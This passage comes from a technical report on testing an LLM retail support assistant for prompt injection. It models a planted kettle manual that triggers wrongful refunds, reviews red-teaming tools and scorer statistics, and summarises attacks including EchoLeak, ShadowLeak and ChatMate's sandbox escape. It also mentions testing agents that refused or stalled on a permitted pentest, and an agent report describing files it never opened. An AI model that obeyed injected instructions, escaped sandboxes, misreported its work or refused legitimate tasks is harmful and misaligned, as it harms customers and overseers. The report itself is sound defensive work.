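| 5. Validation | Application code accepts the order number and amount | Code checks that the order belongs to this customer and qualifies for a refund |
| 6. Approval | A small refund goes through without a person | The customer confirms the refund on a separate screen |
| 7. Payment | The refund tool pays out | The tool pays only to the original card, within a daily limit |

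The controls at steps 1 and 2 close only one channel, so an instruction in an order's notes field would bypass them. The control at step 4 works only some of the time. Reddy and Gujral suggest that strictly separating trusted and untrusted text could have blocked EchoLeak, but adaptive attacks often got past labels such as those used in Spotlighting. The check at step 5 applies to every channel and model, including the fallback on Bedrock, but it can't stop an unwanted refund on an eligible order.

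The testers need to test each control separately, as with the filters around a model. If the guardrail blocks the manual at step 4, they learn nothing about the order check at step 5.

### Why no single team sees the chain

The records of this attack are in several accounts:

| Place | Log | What it may lack |
|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud | Data Access audit log, which can record both the upload and later reads | Any entry at all, unless the retailer has turned it on for storage |
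| Azure | Resource log of calls to the model | The text of the prompt and answer |
| AWS, if the gateway has switched models | CloudTrail and Bedrock's model invocation log | The text, unless the retailer has turned on invocation logging |
| The retailer's application | Conversation, retrieved passages and tool calls | Whatever the developers chose not to record |
| The payment system | Order number, amount and time | The reason the model requested the refund |

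Different people usually manage these accounts. At the retailer, the acquired company's staff may run the document store while developers watch Azure and the finance team checks refunds. None of them would see anything unusual, because a file upload, a successful model call and a one-cent refund all look normal.

The logs are also hard to join because no value appears in all three. Google's log has a file name, Azure's has a request number, and the payment system's has an order number. The application can link them by writing one record with the conversation, the version of each retrieved document, the provider's request number and the order number. To test this, the testers show the retailer's staff the one-cent refund and measure how long they take to trace it back to the manual.

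Some attacks leave no trace on the customer's own systems. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* discusses ShadowLeak, a 2025 attack in which ChatGPT's research agent read a hidden instruction in an email and sent inbox data to an attacker. OpenAI's servers made the outgoing request, so a company that monitored its own browsers and computers might have had no record of it.

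### The assume-breach test

In an assume-breach test, the testers assume that the attacker has already succeeded. They write the model's output themselves, using the dummy server from the gateway tests, and examine only the consequences.

The test measures the last factor in this formula:

wrongful refunds = conversations × share that retrieve the manual × share in which the model follows it × share of requests that the tool pays

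Suppose the retailer has 2,000 kettle conversations a month, and 20 of the 50 trial questions returned the manual. If the model follows the instruction in 6% of the conversations that return the manual, it will request 2,000 × 40% × 6% = 48 wrongful refunds a month. The retailer loses money only on the requests the tool pays, so a tool that refused them all would prevent the loss even if a new model followed the instruction every time.

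The test also needs only 60 tool calls to cover every combination of six kinds of order, five amounts and two login states. One run of each is mostly enough, because ordinary code usually handles the same request the same way each time. An adaptive search for injections across every channel and class would have taken 14,400 model calls. The testers send no adversarial prompts to a rented model, so they don't have to wait for AWS. Together with the output tests, these calls could fill five of the six empty cells in the refund tool's column of the coverage matrix, and the output-handling cell for the logs. This would raise the larger scope's coverage from 26 to 32 of 45 cells, or 71%. Filling the three gateway cells as well would bring it to 35, or 78%.

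The test makes these savings by not measuring how often an injection works, which channels carry it, or whether anyone would notice the failed attempts that usually come first. A retailer that ran only this test couldn't tell whether to expect one bad refund request a year or 48 a month. The test also covers only the tool calls that the testers think of.

The test may exaggerate the danger too. Testers can read each reply before choosing the next call, while an attacker who plants a manual normally has to write all the instructions in advance. A ten-step theft that works on the dummy server might never work through a real model. But attackers can sometimes get interactive control. HeadTopics' *RubrikがMicrosoft 365 Copilotの脆弱性と攻撃手法ChatMateを公開、リモートプロンプト実行によりサンドボックスから脱出* describes ChatMate, an attack that the security company Rubrik reported to Microsoft in February 2026. A document with hidden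 instructions made Copilot break out of its code sandbox and open a two-way channel. In the demonstration, the attacker typed requests for passwords and meeting summaries, and the victim's Copilot answered them, while the victim saw only a harmless reply about the document. Microsoft fixed the flaw in April.

Testers can get most of the benefit of both methods by running the assume-breach test first. If 57 of the 60 tool calls fail safely and the other three give an attacker something useful, testers can focus their injection attempts on getting the real model to make one of those three.

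## Automated tools, repeated trials and what a clean result proves

Testers can make the 60 tool calls in an assume-breach test by hand in an afternoon. But getting the real model to request one of the dangerous refunds may take thousands of attempts, so testers need software to send the attacks and score the results.

### How an automated test runs

An automated test has four parts. An attack generator produces adversarial text, a target connector delivers it and collects the response, a scorer classifies the attempt as a success or a failure, and a report lists the outcomes. Brokman, Hofman and colleagues (2024) found roughly this design in all four tools they compared in *Insights and Current Gaps in Open-Source LLM Vulnerability Scanners*.

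The generator may use a fixed list of attacks or have a language model write new ones. The scorer may look for particular words or use a language model to judge the reply. In a multi-turn attack, the scorer can also control when the tool stops. If it wrongly reports success after the second message, the tool never sends the third, which might have worked.

To test the planted manual, the connector has to upload a file to Google Cloud, wait for the search index to copy it, log in as a customer and ask about kettles. The scorer then has to check the payment records. Testers will probably have to write both parts themselves. If they point a tool directly at the Azure model's endpoint instead, they test the model without the retailer's system prompt, documents or refund tool, and the report may look just as complete.

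### What each tool can observe

| Tool | What it does | What it observes | What it misses on the support assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| garak | Sends known attacks to a model and mostly matches the replies against patterns | The model's replies | Whether a refund went through |
| PyRIT | Runs single messages or whole conversations, often with one model attacking and another scoring | The conversation, and some errors and blocks | Permissions and tool calls, unless testers add code for them |
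| promptfoo | Evaluates prompts and runs attacks from a catalog | The replies to its probes | Business rules that nobody has described to it |
| Prowler | Compares settings on AWS, Azure and Google Cloud with a list of rules | Cloud settings and permissions | Anything the model does |

*garak* (2024) lists the tool's components as generators, probes, detectors and buffs. The generator is the model under test, probes hold the attacks, detectors score the replies, and buffs alter the prompts. The version that Brokman and colleagues tested had more than 20 pairs of attack and scorer and relied mainly on fixed attacks and string matching. Such tests are inexpensive to run and easy to repeat, but they have the same limits as any fixed list of attacks.

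*Agentic Security* (Noumi, Nowshin and colleagues, 2026), a review of ten security tools, treats Microsoft's PyRIT as the reference tool for adversarial tests of models. But its developers still label it alpha software, and its scorers and storage format change between minor releases, so a retailer that wants to repeat a test next year should record the exact version. Cloud Security Alliance's *Evaluating PyRIT for Agentic AI Red Teaming* notes that PyRIT has no built-in model of an agent's state, authorization or tool execution. To check for a refund, testers have to connect it to the payment records.

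Noumi and colleagues found that promptfoo's attacks overlap heavily with PyRIT's, so running both may add little coverage. They also found that most such tools accept only a short description of the target, so the attacks suit a generic chatbot better than a shop's chatbot with a $50 refund limit. They advise buyers to consider promptfoo's change of ownership when judging its neutrality. Promptfoo's free version allows 10,000 probes a month.

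Prowler takes one command to run, but getting read-only credentials for it can take weeks in a company with strict approval rules, so the retailer should request them when it writes to AWS. Access problems can be harder to notice with ordinary web scanners. Noumi and colleagues describe scanners that ran without error while logged out and so missed everything behind the login. On the retailer's website, that could include the whole support chat.

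### AI-driven testers

Some products replace the fixed sequence of steps with an agent that chooses tools, reads their output and decides what to try next. Noumi and colleagues built one, called Inspectra, and describe what went wrong. They report no accuracy figures, and most of their numbers come from formulas with assumed inputs, so the paper is more useful for its list of failures than for its measurements.

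The worst failure would be an agent leaving the agreed scope. A testing firm might put "attack only the retailer's systems" in the agent's system prompt, but an instruction injected into something the agent reads could override it. Noumi and colleagues call such a prompt "a request rather than a control". They recommend that ordinary code check every tool call against a list of authorized targets before running it. A hijacked agent could still propose an attack on the courier company, but the code would block it.

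Noumi and colleagues conclude that the probability of an out-of-scope call is then zero. This is true only if the code can determine where a call will end up. The retailer's gateway is on the authorized list, but failover could still send an adversarial prompt to Bedrock. The code has to check credentials as well as addresses, because an agent that finds the courier's key in the retailer's logs may try it.

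An agent scanning several clouds can also run out of room in the model's input. In one of Noumi and colleagues' scans, the final report described files the agent had never opened, because the early evidence no longer fitted. In their example, the input holds 200,000 tokens, standing instructions take up 12,000, and each phase of the scan adds 28,000 tokens of evidence, so only six phases fit. An agent that reviewed identities, storage and networks on Azure, then on AWS, then on Google Cloud would have lost all the Azure evidence by the ninth phase. That includes the stored key that leads to Google Cloud, so the agent couldn't find the path between the two. Noumi and colleagues' remedy is to save the evidence outside the conversation and pass on only short summaries, though a summary that omitted the key ID would lose the path too.

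Some failures in a testing tool look like clean results. A sub-agent sometimes finished without writing its results, and unless other code detected this, the scan skipped a whole class of vulnerability. A model that composed attacks began refusing after its vendor tightened a safety filter. If nobody noticed, the retailer's assistant would seem to have become more secure. Noumi and colleagues recommend running a small set of known checks before each test. Testers could also run the tool on a copy of the assistant with a deliberate weakness. If the tool finds nothing there, a clean result on the real assistant is little evidence that it is secure.

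Two customers scanned unchanged code twice and got different numbers of findings. Testers can measure how well two runs agree by dividing the number of findings common to both by the total number of distinct findings. If one run reports eight problems, another reports nine, and five appear in both, the agreement is 5 ÷ 12, or 42%. Someone who saw only one run would have missed at least three problems.

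### NIST's hijacking tests

*Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), describes experiments that NIST published in January 2025. CAISI uses "agent hijacking" to mean indirect prompt injection that makes an agent take harmful actions. The experiments used AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated agents, to test Anthropic's October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was then among the most resistant models.

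Each scenario paired a legitimate task from the user with a malicious task hidden in the data. CAISI and red teamers from the UK's AISI developed new attacks on a random selection of tasks in AgentDojo's simulated workplace, then tested them on tasks they had held back, so that they couldn't tune the attacks to the test. The strongest existing attack succeeded in 11% of cases and the strongest new one in 81%. The new attacks also worked in AgentDojo's other environments (travel, banking and Slack).

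CAISI then tried each attack 25 times on five malicious tasks, which ranged from sending a harmless email to stealing files and demanding a ransom. The average success rate rose from 57% on one attempt to 80% over 25. Success rates differed widely among the tasks, and the rate was high for one of the most damaging, getting the agent to download and run a malicious script. The retailer's testers should likewise report wrongful refunds separately from marker words.

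The model is long out of date, but CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes a much larger test about a year later. More than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts against 13 leading models, and at least one attempt succeeded against every model. This is limited evidence because, with an average of about 19,000 attempts per model, a model that failed once counts the same as one that failed thousands of times. CAISI reports that the models differed sharply and that more capable models were not consistently more secure.

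Attacks that succeeded on the more resistant models often worked on the less resistant ones, but not the other way around. If AWS grants permission, the retailer's testers should develop attacks on the more resistant of the two models and replay them on the other. They would learn little about the more resistant model from failed replays in the opposite direction.

### The chance of success over many attempts

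If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, then:

chance of at least one success in *k* attempts = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

An attack that works 1% of the time has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts. A retailer that considers a 1% failure rate acceptable should therefore ask how many attempts a customer can make before anyone notices.

The assumption of independence fails in CAISI's results. With *p* at 57%, the formula gives a more than 99.9999% chance of success over 25 attempts, but CAISI measured 80%. One possible explanation is that some scenarios were easy and others nearly impossible. If an attack worked 71% of the time in four fifths of scenarios and never in the rest, the average success rate would be 57% for one attempt and 80% for 25. The real mix was surely more complicated, but averaging over different scenarios and then applying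 the formula will exaggerate the risk.

Other kinds of dependence can make the formula too optimistic. An attacker who learns from each refusal is more likely to succeed on the fiftieth attempt than on the first, as adaptive attacks have shown. If the provider suspends the account after 20 attempts, later attempts cannot succeed, at least until the attacker opens another account.

### What zero successes can show

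Suppose that *n* attempts all fail. The success rate could still be above zero, because a rare success may not have come up. If the true rate is *p*, the chance that all *n* attempts fail is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives a 95% upper bound:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

If the true rate were above the bound, the testers would have seen a clean result less than 5% of the time. For 50 attempts, the bound is 5.8%. The last column below assumes the true rate equals the bound.

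| Attempts, all failed | 95% upper bound on the success rate | Chance of at least one success in 100 more attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | Over 99.99% |
| 50 | 5.8% | 99.75% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 26% |
| 5,841 | 0.051% | 5% |

The bound is an upper limit rather than an estimate of the true rate, which might be zero after 50 failures. The last column shows only what the testers haven't ruled out. Still, "50 attempts, no successes" does not prove that a retailer's system is secure, because the result is also compatible with an attacker who keeps trying being almost certain to succeed.

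Running more attempts is fairly cheap. At three model calls per attempt and 40 calls a minute, the 5,841 attempts in the last row would take a little over seven hours and cost about $480 at the Claude Opus 5 prices used earlier. Deciding what to send is harder. If the testers send one instruction 5,841 times, the bound applies only to that instruction, on that model, with those settings.

Repeats can also make a sample look larger than it is. Suppose testers make 50 attempts by sending ten prompts five times each. If each prompt either always works or never does, the repeats add no information, and the sample is effectively ten attempts, with a bound of 26%. Testers should therefore report the number of different prompts as well as the number of attempts.

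A varied set of prompts may still leave out the attacks that work. In the competition data that Damianakis and Psounis collected, only about 2% of distinct submissions achieved their goal. A tester who drew 50 prompts at random with that success rate would find no working attack 36% of the time. An attacker doesn't draw prompts at random, and will keep using one that works.

Damianakis and Psounis also cite ASPIRE, a study that compared two ways of searching for attacks. A search that kept refining what had already worked succeeded in 45.5% of cases and found 24 distinct vulnerabilities, while one that kept trying new approaches succeeded in 40.0% but found 81. This is another reason to report coverage alongside the attack success rate.

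### When the scorer is wrong

These calculations assume that the scorer is always right. Let *q* be the success rate that the scorer reports. Its sensitivity, *Se*, is the share of real successes that it detects, and its specificity, *Sp*, is the share of real failures that it correctly classifies. The reported rate combines detected successes with false alarms:

*q* = *p* × *Se* + (1 − *p*) × (1 − *Sp*)

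Solving for the true rate gives:

*p* = (*q* + *Sp* − 1) ÷ (*Se* + *Sp* − 1)

If a tool reports an 8% success rate, and its scorer has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95%, the true rate is *p* = 0.03 ÷ 0.75 = 4%. In 1,000 attempts, 40 succeed. The scorer detects 32 of these, misses eight, and wrongly flags 48 of the 960 failures as successes. So 60% of the 80 reported successes are false.

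The correction depends on accurate values for *Se* and *Sp*. With the same scorer, a reported rate of 3% would give an estimated true rate of about −3%, which is impossible. Either chance produced fewer false alarms than expected, or the scorer is more specific on this system than on the one where its specificity was measured.

A clean result is also weaker evidence when the scorer misses successful attacks. If the scorer detects 80% of real successes and reports none in 50 attempts, the upper bound on the success rate rises from 5.8% to 5.8% ÷ 0.8 = 7.3%. Checking payment records avoids most of this error for refunds, but there may be no such record for a misleading answer about the returns policy.

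PyRIT's developers have tried to measure the accuracy of their own scorers. Song (2026) explains in *Scoring Scorers* that the earliest ones looked for a leaked password or the word "Sorry". Model-based scorers could handle more complex replies, but they sometimes flagged harmless text that sounded dangerous and missed harmful text with polite disclaimers. Microsoft therefore had people grade several hundred pairs of prompts and replies. PyRIT can now display a scorer's accuracy beside a test's results if someone has evaluated that exact combination of model, instructions and settings.

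Those figures may not apply to a kettle shop, so the retailer's testers should read every flagged attempt and a random sample of the rest. If real successes are rare, a small sample may contain none, and the testers still won't know how many the scorer misses.

### Refusals that look like successes

A scorer that searches for particular words can mistake a refusal for a successful jailbreak. Noumi and colleagues' tool once reported many successful jailbreaks, but most were refusals that quoted the harmful phrase. They estimate that a simple pattern-matching scorer might detect 90% of real successes but also flag 30% of failures. If 5% of attempts succeed, only 14% of flagged attempts would be real successes. The 90%, 30% and 5% figures are illustrative, not measured.

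Eric, who had compared his own list of risks with OWASP's, ran ten scenarios five times each against a program that summarizes events, using a model on his own computer. In one scenario, the planted marker appeared in one of the five replies, but that reply was a refusal that repeated the marker without leaking anything. In another, the marker appeared three times, and the model leaked the secret each time. A scorer that looked only for markers would have counted four successes instead of three.

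He also warns against reading three successes in five attempts as a 60% success rate. The exact 95% confidence interval runs from about 15% to 95%. With no successes in five attempts, the upper bound is 45%.

Testers can avoid some false alarms by choosing a marker that doesn't appear in the instruction. If the instruction is to end with the capital of Peru, the marker is "Lima", so a refusal that quotes the instruction won't trigger the scorer. Microsoft's *Refusal Scorer* recommends using separate model calls to detect refusals and to rate how harmful a reply is.

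A second scorer can check whatever the first one flags. In Noumi and colleagues' example, adding a second scorer that detects 85% of real successes and flags 10% of failures raises the share of flagged attempts that are real successes from 14% to 57%. But because both scorers have to flag an attempt, sensitivity falls from 90% to about 77%, which makes a clean result weaker evidence that no attempt succeeded. If both scorers use the same model, they may make the same mistakes, and the second would then add little.

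### Errors and blocks that look like failures

Some attempts have no clear result because the request timed out, a filter cut off the reply or the scorer's model returned unreadable output. Noumi and colleagues cite an issue on PyRIT's public tracker about scorers that recorded such cases as failed attacks. They confirmed the problem in their own evaluation and argue that it makes the target look safer than it is. Filters may be most likely to cut off replies when an attack is working.

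According to Microsoft's *True/False Scorers*, PyRIT's refusal scorer counts a fully blocked reply as a refusal without calling a model. It scores a partly blocked reply on the text that got through. Counting a full block as a failed attack is reasonable if the testers want to know whether a customer could see forbidden text. But a filter might block the assistant's final message after the refund tool has already issued a refund, and the testers would then need the payment records to see that the attack succeeded.

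The UK's AISI handles these cases differently in its testing tool, Inspect. Under UK AISI's *Scoring Policy*, attempts that the scorer can't judge stay out of the calculation, and the tool counts them separately. By default, attempts that end in an error also stay out, and the tool records the error. This choice affects the result. Suppose that 100 attempts produce 4 successes, 76 failures and 20 unclear cases:

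| Treatment of the 20 unclear cases | Reported success rate |
|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 4 ÷ 100 = 4% |
| Leave them out | 4 ÷ 80 = 5% |
| Count them as successes | 24 ÷ 100 = 24% |

Leaving out the 20 blocked cases doesn't remove the bias if successful attacks are more likely to end in a block. The true success rate could be anywhere from 4% to 24%, so the report should give that range until someone has read those cases.

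Testers can also lose the number of attempts when they move results into another program. DefectDojo's *PyRIT* explains how DefectDojo, a program for tracking security findings, imports PyRIT's results. DefectDojo rates successes as high severity, undetermined attempts as low and errors as informational, and it leaves out failures. Leaving out failures is sensible for a list of things to fix, but it means an empty list could result from 5,000 failed attacks or from a test that nobody ran.

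### How far tools and benchmarks disagree

In 2024, Brokman and colleagues at Fujitsu measured scorer errors in garak, PyRIT, Giskard and Meta's CyberSecEval. They ran the tools against four models, with about 5,000 adversarial prompts in total, and labeled more than 1,000 replies by hand. Every tool's scorers made notable errors. Garak had the highest error rate, up to 37% in detecting successful attacks, and PyRIT's model-based scorers were the most reliable.

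The tools that relied on fixed attacks also reported the highest success rates. Garak's ranged from about 20% to nearly 70%, depending on the type of attack. But each tool used its own attacks and scorer, so some of the reported successes could be false alarms. The comparison is also two years old and tested PyRIT 0.2.2, while Noumi and colleagues mention version 0.14. It is still a good reason not to compare vendors' success rates unless they used the same attacks and scorer.

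A tool's catalog may also contain far fewer distinct attacks than its size suggests. Iyer, Jamshidi and colleagues (2026), in *Talk is (Not) Cheap*, used a language model to extract attacks from 932 papers. One well-known method appeared under 29 names. After merging duplicates, the researchers sorted the attacks into a grid with four goals and six techniques. They then checked which of the 24 cells three public benchmarks cover:

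| Benchmark | What it tests | Cells covered |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | Jailbreaks that produce harmful text | 4, two of them only partly |
| InjecAgent | Indirect injection that hijacks tools or steals data | 2 |
| AgentDojo | Indirect injection that hijacks tools or steals data | The same 2 |

Together the three benchmarks cover at most six of the 24 cells (25%). Adding three more benchmarks, all focused on jailbreaks, covered no new cells. None of the six benchmarks includes attacks that disrupt the service or run up its cost, although one published attack made a model produce 46 times as many tokens. The retailer would have to design its own cost tests, such as the request to compare every kettle manual.

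Iyer and colleagues write that the three benchmarks have no overlapping cells, but their table shows that InjecAgent and AgentDojo cover the same two cells. The grid also contains no published attacks that use indirect injection to steal data, although both of those benchmarks test for them and EchoLeak was such an attack. The boundaries between cells therefore seem uncertain.

The 25% figure counts every cell equally, as the retailer's own coverage figures do. Coverage is about 80% when cells are weighted by the number of attack types in each, because the benchmarks test what researchers study most. Neither figure measures risk to the retailer. Some of the untested cells involve manipulating a model's internals, which a customer who rents the model mostly can't do. The researchers work at Palo Alto Networks, which sells AI security products and may benefit from evidence of gaps. However,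 anyone can check the empty row for service disruption against the benchmarks' documentation.

*The Devil is in the Context* (2026) similarly concludes that the number of prompt-injection attacks in a benchmark doesn't establish how much of the problem the benchmark covers. It asks benchmark developers to list the types and combinations of attack they test, what they deliberately left out, and what they couldn't determine. The retailer could ask the same of its testers. Instead of "no successful injections in 5,841 attempts", they could report that they sent one instruction in a kettle manual to the Azure model 5,841 times with the guardrail on, that the payment records showed no resulting refund, and that nobody tested the Bedrock model.

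## What published results show that assessments find and miss

Companies that sell AI security tests often claim that ordinary penetration tests miss prompt injection. Outpost24's *AI Penetration Testing*, for example, says that tests built for web applications are "likely to miss" prompt injection and poisoned retrieval documents, but it offers no data. Cobalt, which also sells AI tests, goes further in its *AI and Pentesting Pulse Report 2026*, warning that a company that folds AI tests into its web testing program "misses the attack surface entirely".

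"Miss" could mean three things here. The model may have been out of scope, so nobody sent it an adversarial prompt. The testers may have tested badly for prompt injection. Or they may have found a flaw that the company then left open, in which case the testers didn't miss it but an attacker can still use it. The retailer would need a wider contract in the first case, better testers in the second, and more of its engineers' time in the third.

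### Cobalt's test records and survey

Cobalt publishes evidence from its test records and from a survey of 455 security leaders and practitioners, and news coverage tends to blend the two. Cyentia Institute's *State of Pentesting Report 2026* (2026), written with Cobalt, analyzes the records of more than 16,500 Cobalt tests at nearly 3,000 organizations over five years.

| Cobalt's 2026 figure | Kind of evidence |
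|---|---|
| 32% of findings in AI tests were high risk, against 12% across all tests | Test records |
| Companies fixed 38.4% of high-risk AI findings, up from 21% a year earlier | Test records |
| The median time to fix one rose from 19 days to 36 | Test records |
| 78% of teams had seen automated tools miss critical flaws | Survey |
| 9% favored full automation, down from 29% | Survey |

The survey answers need more caution. In the same survey, 57% of leaders said their company consistently met its deadlines for fixing flaws, but only 15% of practitioners agreed. The 78% figure is the share of teams that had noticed a miss, so it doesn't show what share of flaws the tools miss. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trust in Automated AI Vulnerability Scanning Collapses to 9%, New Study Finds* describes the drop from 29% to 9% as a fall in the share of organizations "relying entirely" on automation.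 Cobalt's own pages describe it as a fall in openness to full automation or preference for it, which is a change in attitude but not necessarily in practice.

Cobalt also reports that for two years running, AI findings have been high risk at 2.7 times the usual rate. But Cyentia Institute's *State of Pentesting Report 2025* (2025) gave a ratio of about 2.5, based on 32% for AI findings and 13% for the comparison group. That edition covered ten years of tests instead of five, so the comparison group also changed.

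The mix of findings has changed much more. Cobalt's *State of LLM Security Report 2025* lists SQL injection (19.4%), insecure output handling (14.5%) and prompt injection (11.5%) as the most common findings in its 2024 AI tests. In Cobalt's *The AI Pentesting Pulse*, which uses 2026 data, prompt injection accounts for 37.6%, insecure output handling for 10.2%, sensitive information disclosure for 6.2% and excessive agency for 4%.

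Part of the increase could come from a change in what Cobalt counts, since its 2026 breakdown lists only AI-specific classes. But removing SQL injection and stored cross-site scripting (planted web code that runs in other users' browsers) from the 2024 total would raise prompt injection's share only to about 16%. It is more likely that clients asked for prompt injection tests more often or testers got better at them, since applications seem unlikely to have become so much easier to inject in two years. Either change would mean that many of the 2024 tests missed injections that would have worked.

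### Edgescan's figures

Edgescan's *2026 Vulnerability Statistics Report* (2026) covers thousands of penetration tests and scans that the company ran in 2025. Prompt injection made up 4.17% of high and critical findings on internal web applications and APIs. This probably represents nine of 216 findings, because all ten percentages in the same table are multiples of 1/216. In Edgescan's expert-led tests, "LLM jailbreak" made up 8% of critical findings. Edgescan's press release, *Prompt Injection Is the New SQL Injection*, describes these as the first real-world penetration testing data on AI flaws, but Cobalt had published its own a year earlier.

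Cobalt's 37.6% is a share of findings from AI tests, while Edgescan's 4.17% is a share of serious findings on all sorts of internal software, much of which presumably contains no language model, so the two figures don't conflict. Neither figure measures the share of applications that are vulnerable or the share of existing prompt injection flaws that testers found.

Both firms sell testing that combines people with automation, so they benefit if readers conclude that AI systems are dangerous and that scanners aren't enough. That is a reason to check their interpretations, but their test records are more informative than Outpost24's unsupported claim.

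### When the model is out of scope

A test can't find prompt injection if nobody sends the model an adversarial prompt, so the only uncertainty is how common such tests are. Cobalt has published conflicting figures. Its 2025 report says that 66% of organizations regularly assess their generative-AI products, but a heading in the same report says that only one-third do, and the text beneath it says that one-third do not. Cobalt's *Pentesting Pulse Report Reveals Widening Satisfaction Gap* (January 2026), which covers a survey of 150 security leaders, again put the share at one-third. The new sample may have differed, or Cobalt may have repeated the mistaken heading.

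Even the 66% could be too high, because a "regular security assessment" of an AI product might be a web test that doesn't include the model. Payment-card rules allow this (see the section on test plans).

Buyers may also leave prompt injection out of a test because other risks worry them more. When Cobalt asked in 2025 which AI risks concerned companies most, 46% chose sensitive information disclosure, 32% biased decisions and 30% prompt injection. A buyer could easily ask for a test of data leaks without realizing that prompt injection is one of the main ways to cause them.

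Edgescan's tables also list prompt injection among the ten most common serious findings on internal systems but not on public ones, where the tenth accounts for 2.13%. Companies may have put more language models on internal systems or protected the public ones better, or fewer of the public tests may have included the chat window. Edgescan's figures don't show which of these explanations apply.

Some applications are left out of assessments because the company doesn't know about them. Of the surveyed organizations that had an AI incident, 44% blamed shadow AI, meaning AI tools that employees use without approval. In Help Net Security's *Companies keep bolting AI onto their products*, Cobalt's Joe Brinkley explains that companies usually take inventory by looking for servers and network addresses, but shadow AI may be a browser extension whose traffic looks like web browsing.

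The non-profit Center for Internet Security advises organizations to add AI assessments to their penetration testing plans, which suggests that many plans still lack them. This omission is probably the most common reason tests miss prompt injection, but nobody has a reliable count.

### When testers look but don't find it

To measure how often testers miss something, researchers need to know what was there to find. *PI-Hunter* planted malicious instructions in the simulated agents of AgentDojo and other benchmarks, then measured how many of them automated testers could uncover. *PI-Hunter* (2026) compares a baseline that interacts freely with the agent against a new method that uses feedback from each attempt to choose the next. With one type of attack on Gemini 3.1 Pro, the results were:

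| Measure | Baseline | New method |
|---|---|---|
| Share of malicious sources found | 25.5% | 83.4% |
| Share of injected instructions found | 43.6% | 82.4% |

The planted flaws were the same in both tests, so the gap comes from the testing method. A retailer that had bought the baseline test would have received a report with some real findings and no indication that three quarters of the malicious sources were missing. The researchers chose this example to illustrate their method's advantage, and their baseline isn't a professional tester, but they report similar improvements on GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

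The competition that Nasr and colleagues ran gives a rough estimate of how much human testers miss. The best of the participants who attempted every scenario failed to break about a quarter of the scenarios that the group as a whole could break. Participants were competing for prize money and knew they were looking for prompt injection.

Chance can affect an assessment's results as much as the tester's skill. In *Large Empirical Case Study* (2026), researchers adapted a search algorithm called Go-Explore to look for prompt injections in GPT-4o-mini, now an old model. They repeated the search with five random seeds (the numbers that determine a program's random choices) and two ways of tracking progress. The number of findings ranged from 0 to 16. Adding all three planned improvements at once produced no findings. The researchers concluded that results from one seed were often misleading,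 and that averaging over three or four seeds made them much steadier. A retailer whose tester runs an automated search only once could get a clean report by chance, even if its system is vulnerable.

Similar variation occurs in ordinary penetration testing. Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, paid ten professionals to test the same university network of about 8,000 machines for at least ten hours each. Together they found 49 distinct, valid vulnerabilities, but each person found only 3 to 13. The average was about seven, or 14% of the group's total. Most of the professionals found the same two flaws, but most of the others were each found by only one or two people, so an eleventh tester would probably have found some that all ten missed.

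The network was far larger than a support assistant and was not an LLM application, but a company that hires one tester will probably still miss much of what ten would find.

Lin and colleagues also tested AI agents on the network. Two refused the task and another stalled during reconnaissance, so none of the three produced findings. But ARTEMIS, an agent system the researchers built, came second overall, ahead of nine of the ten professionals. Nine of its 11 submitted findings were valid. The survey respondents who had seen scanners miss critical flaws may therefore be right about the tools they used and too pessimistic about newer ones. ARTEMIS ran on models from 2025, and current models are considerably stronger.

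Testers also appear to find prompt injection when they look for it. Kroll's *Uncovering LLM Vulnerabilities* (2026) reports that the firm completed more than 100 assessments with generative-AI components in 2025 and that its assessments "frequently discovered" prompt injection. In one case, a retailer's application read customers' photos of invoices and automatically paid refunds if it could verify the purchase. Kroll's testers laid text over an invoice image and got the application to approve a refund that a person should have reviewed. In another case, they got past a content filter at an online pharmacy and made its assistant give inaccurate information about drugs. Kroll doesn't define "frequently" and, like Cobalt, sells these assessments.

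### When the company leaves it open

Cobalt's test records are the best evidence that companies find serious flaws and leave them open. Companies had fixed 38.4% of the high-risk findings from AI tests, compared with 77.3% of those from API tests. That leaves about 1.6 serious AI flaws open for every one fixed, the worst ratio of any type of test. Cobalt overstates this ratio as two to one.

These figures don't show how many of the open flaws are prompt injections. Cobalt gives prompt injection a frequency of 37.6% and a severity of 34.4%. If the second number is the share rated high risk, as seems likely, then prompt injection's share of all high-risk AI findings is:

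(37.6% × 34.4%) ÷ 32% ≈ 40%

Companies fixed 38.4% of the high-risk findings. Prompt injection made up 40.4% of those findings, but the published totals don't show how many of the fixes were for it. The fix rate for high-risk prompt injections could be anywhere from 0%, if none of the fixes were for them, to 95% (38.4 ÷ 40.4), if all of them were. So "two thirds of AI flaws stay open" doesn't mean that two thirds of prompt injections do.

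The true rate is probably nearer the lower end. Help Net Security gives three reasons for the low rate: few staff understand both security and AI, most AI projects are new, and some fixes depend on the model vendor. Dependence on the vendor is especially relevant to prompt injection, because the retailer can't retrain a rented model. But the retailer can limit how much the refund tool pays out, and a tester might reasonably record the finding as fixed once an injection no longer leads to any loss.

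The median time to fix covers only flaws that companies have fixed, so its rise from 19 days to 36 is hard to interpret. Cobalt thinks companies used to fix only the easy cases and have now started on harder ones, which could account for the whole increase. Suppose there were 100 serious findings each year, and companies fixed 21 in the first year and 38 in the second. The median would be the 11th fastest fix in the first year and midway between the 19th and 20th in the second. If companies fixed the 21 easiest as quickly as before and the other 17 more slowly, the median would rise to nearly the slowest of the original 21 times, even though nobody was working more slowly. But the median would also rise if every fix took longer, and the published figures are consistent with that too.

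Cobalt's *State of Pentesting Report 2026* (2026) uses a better measure, the half-life, or the time taken to fix half of all findings, counting those still open. It was 10 days for the best tenth of companies and 249 days for the worst. On a simple count, companies have fixed fewer than half of their AI findings, so these haven't reached a half-life yet.

Edgescan's average of 54.8 days to fix serious flaws in applications and APIs isn't comparable with Cobalt's 36 days. Edgescan's figure is a mean, which a few very slow fixes can raise a lot, and the slowest took 277 days. It also covers all kinds of software.

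### Biases in test data

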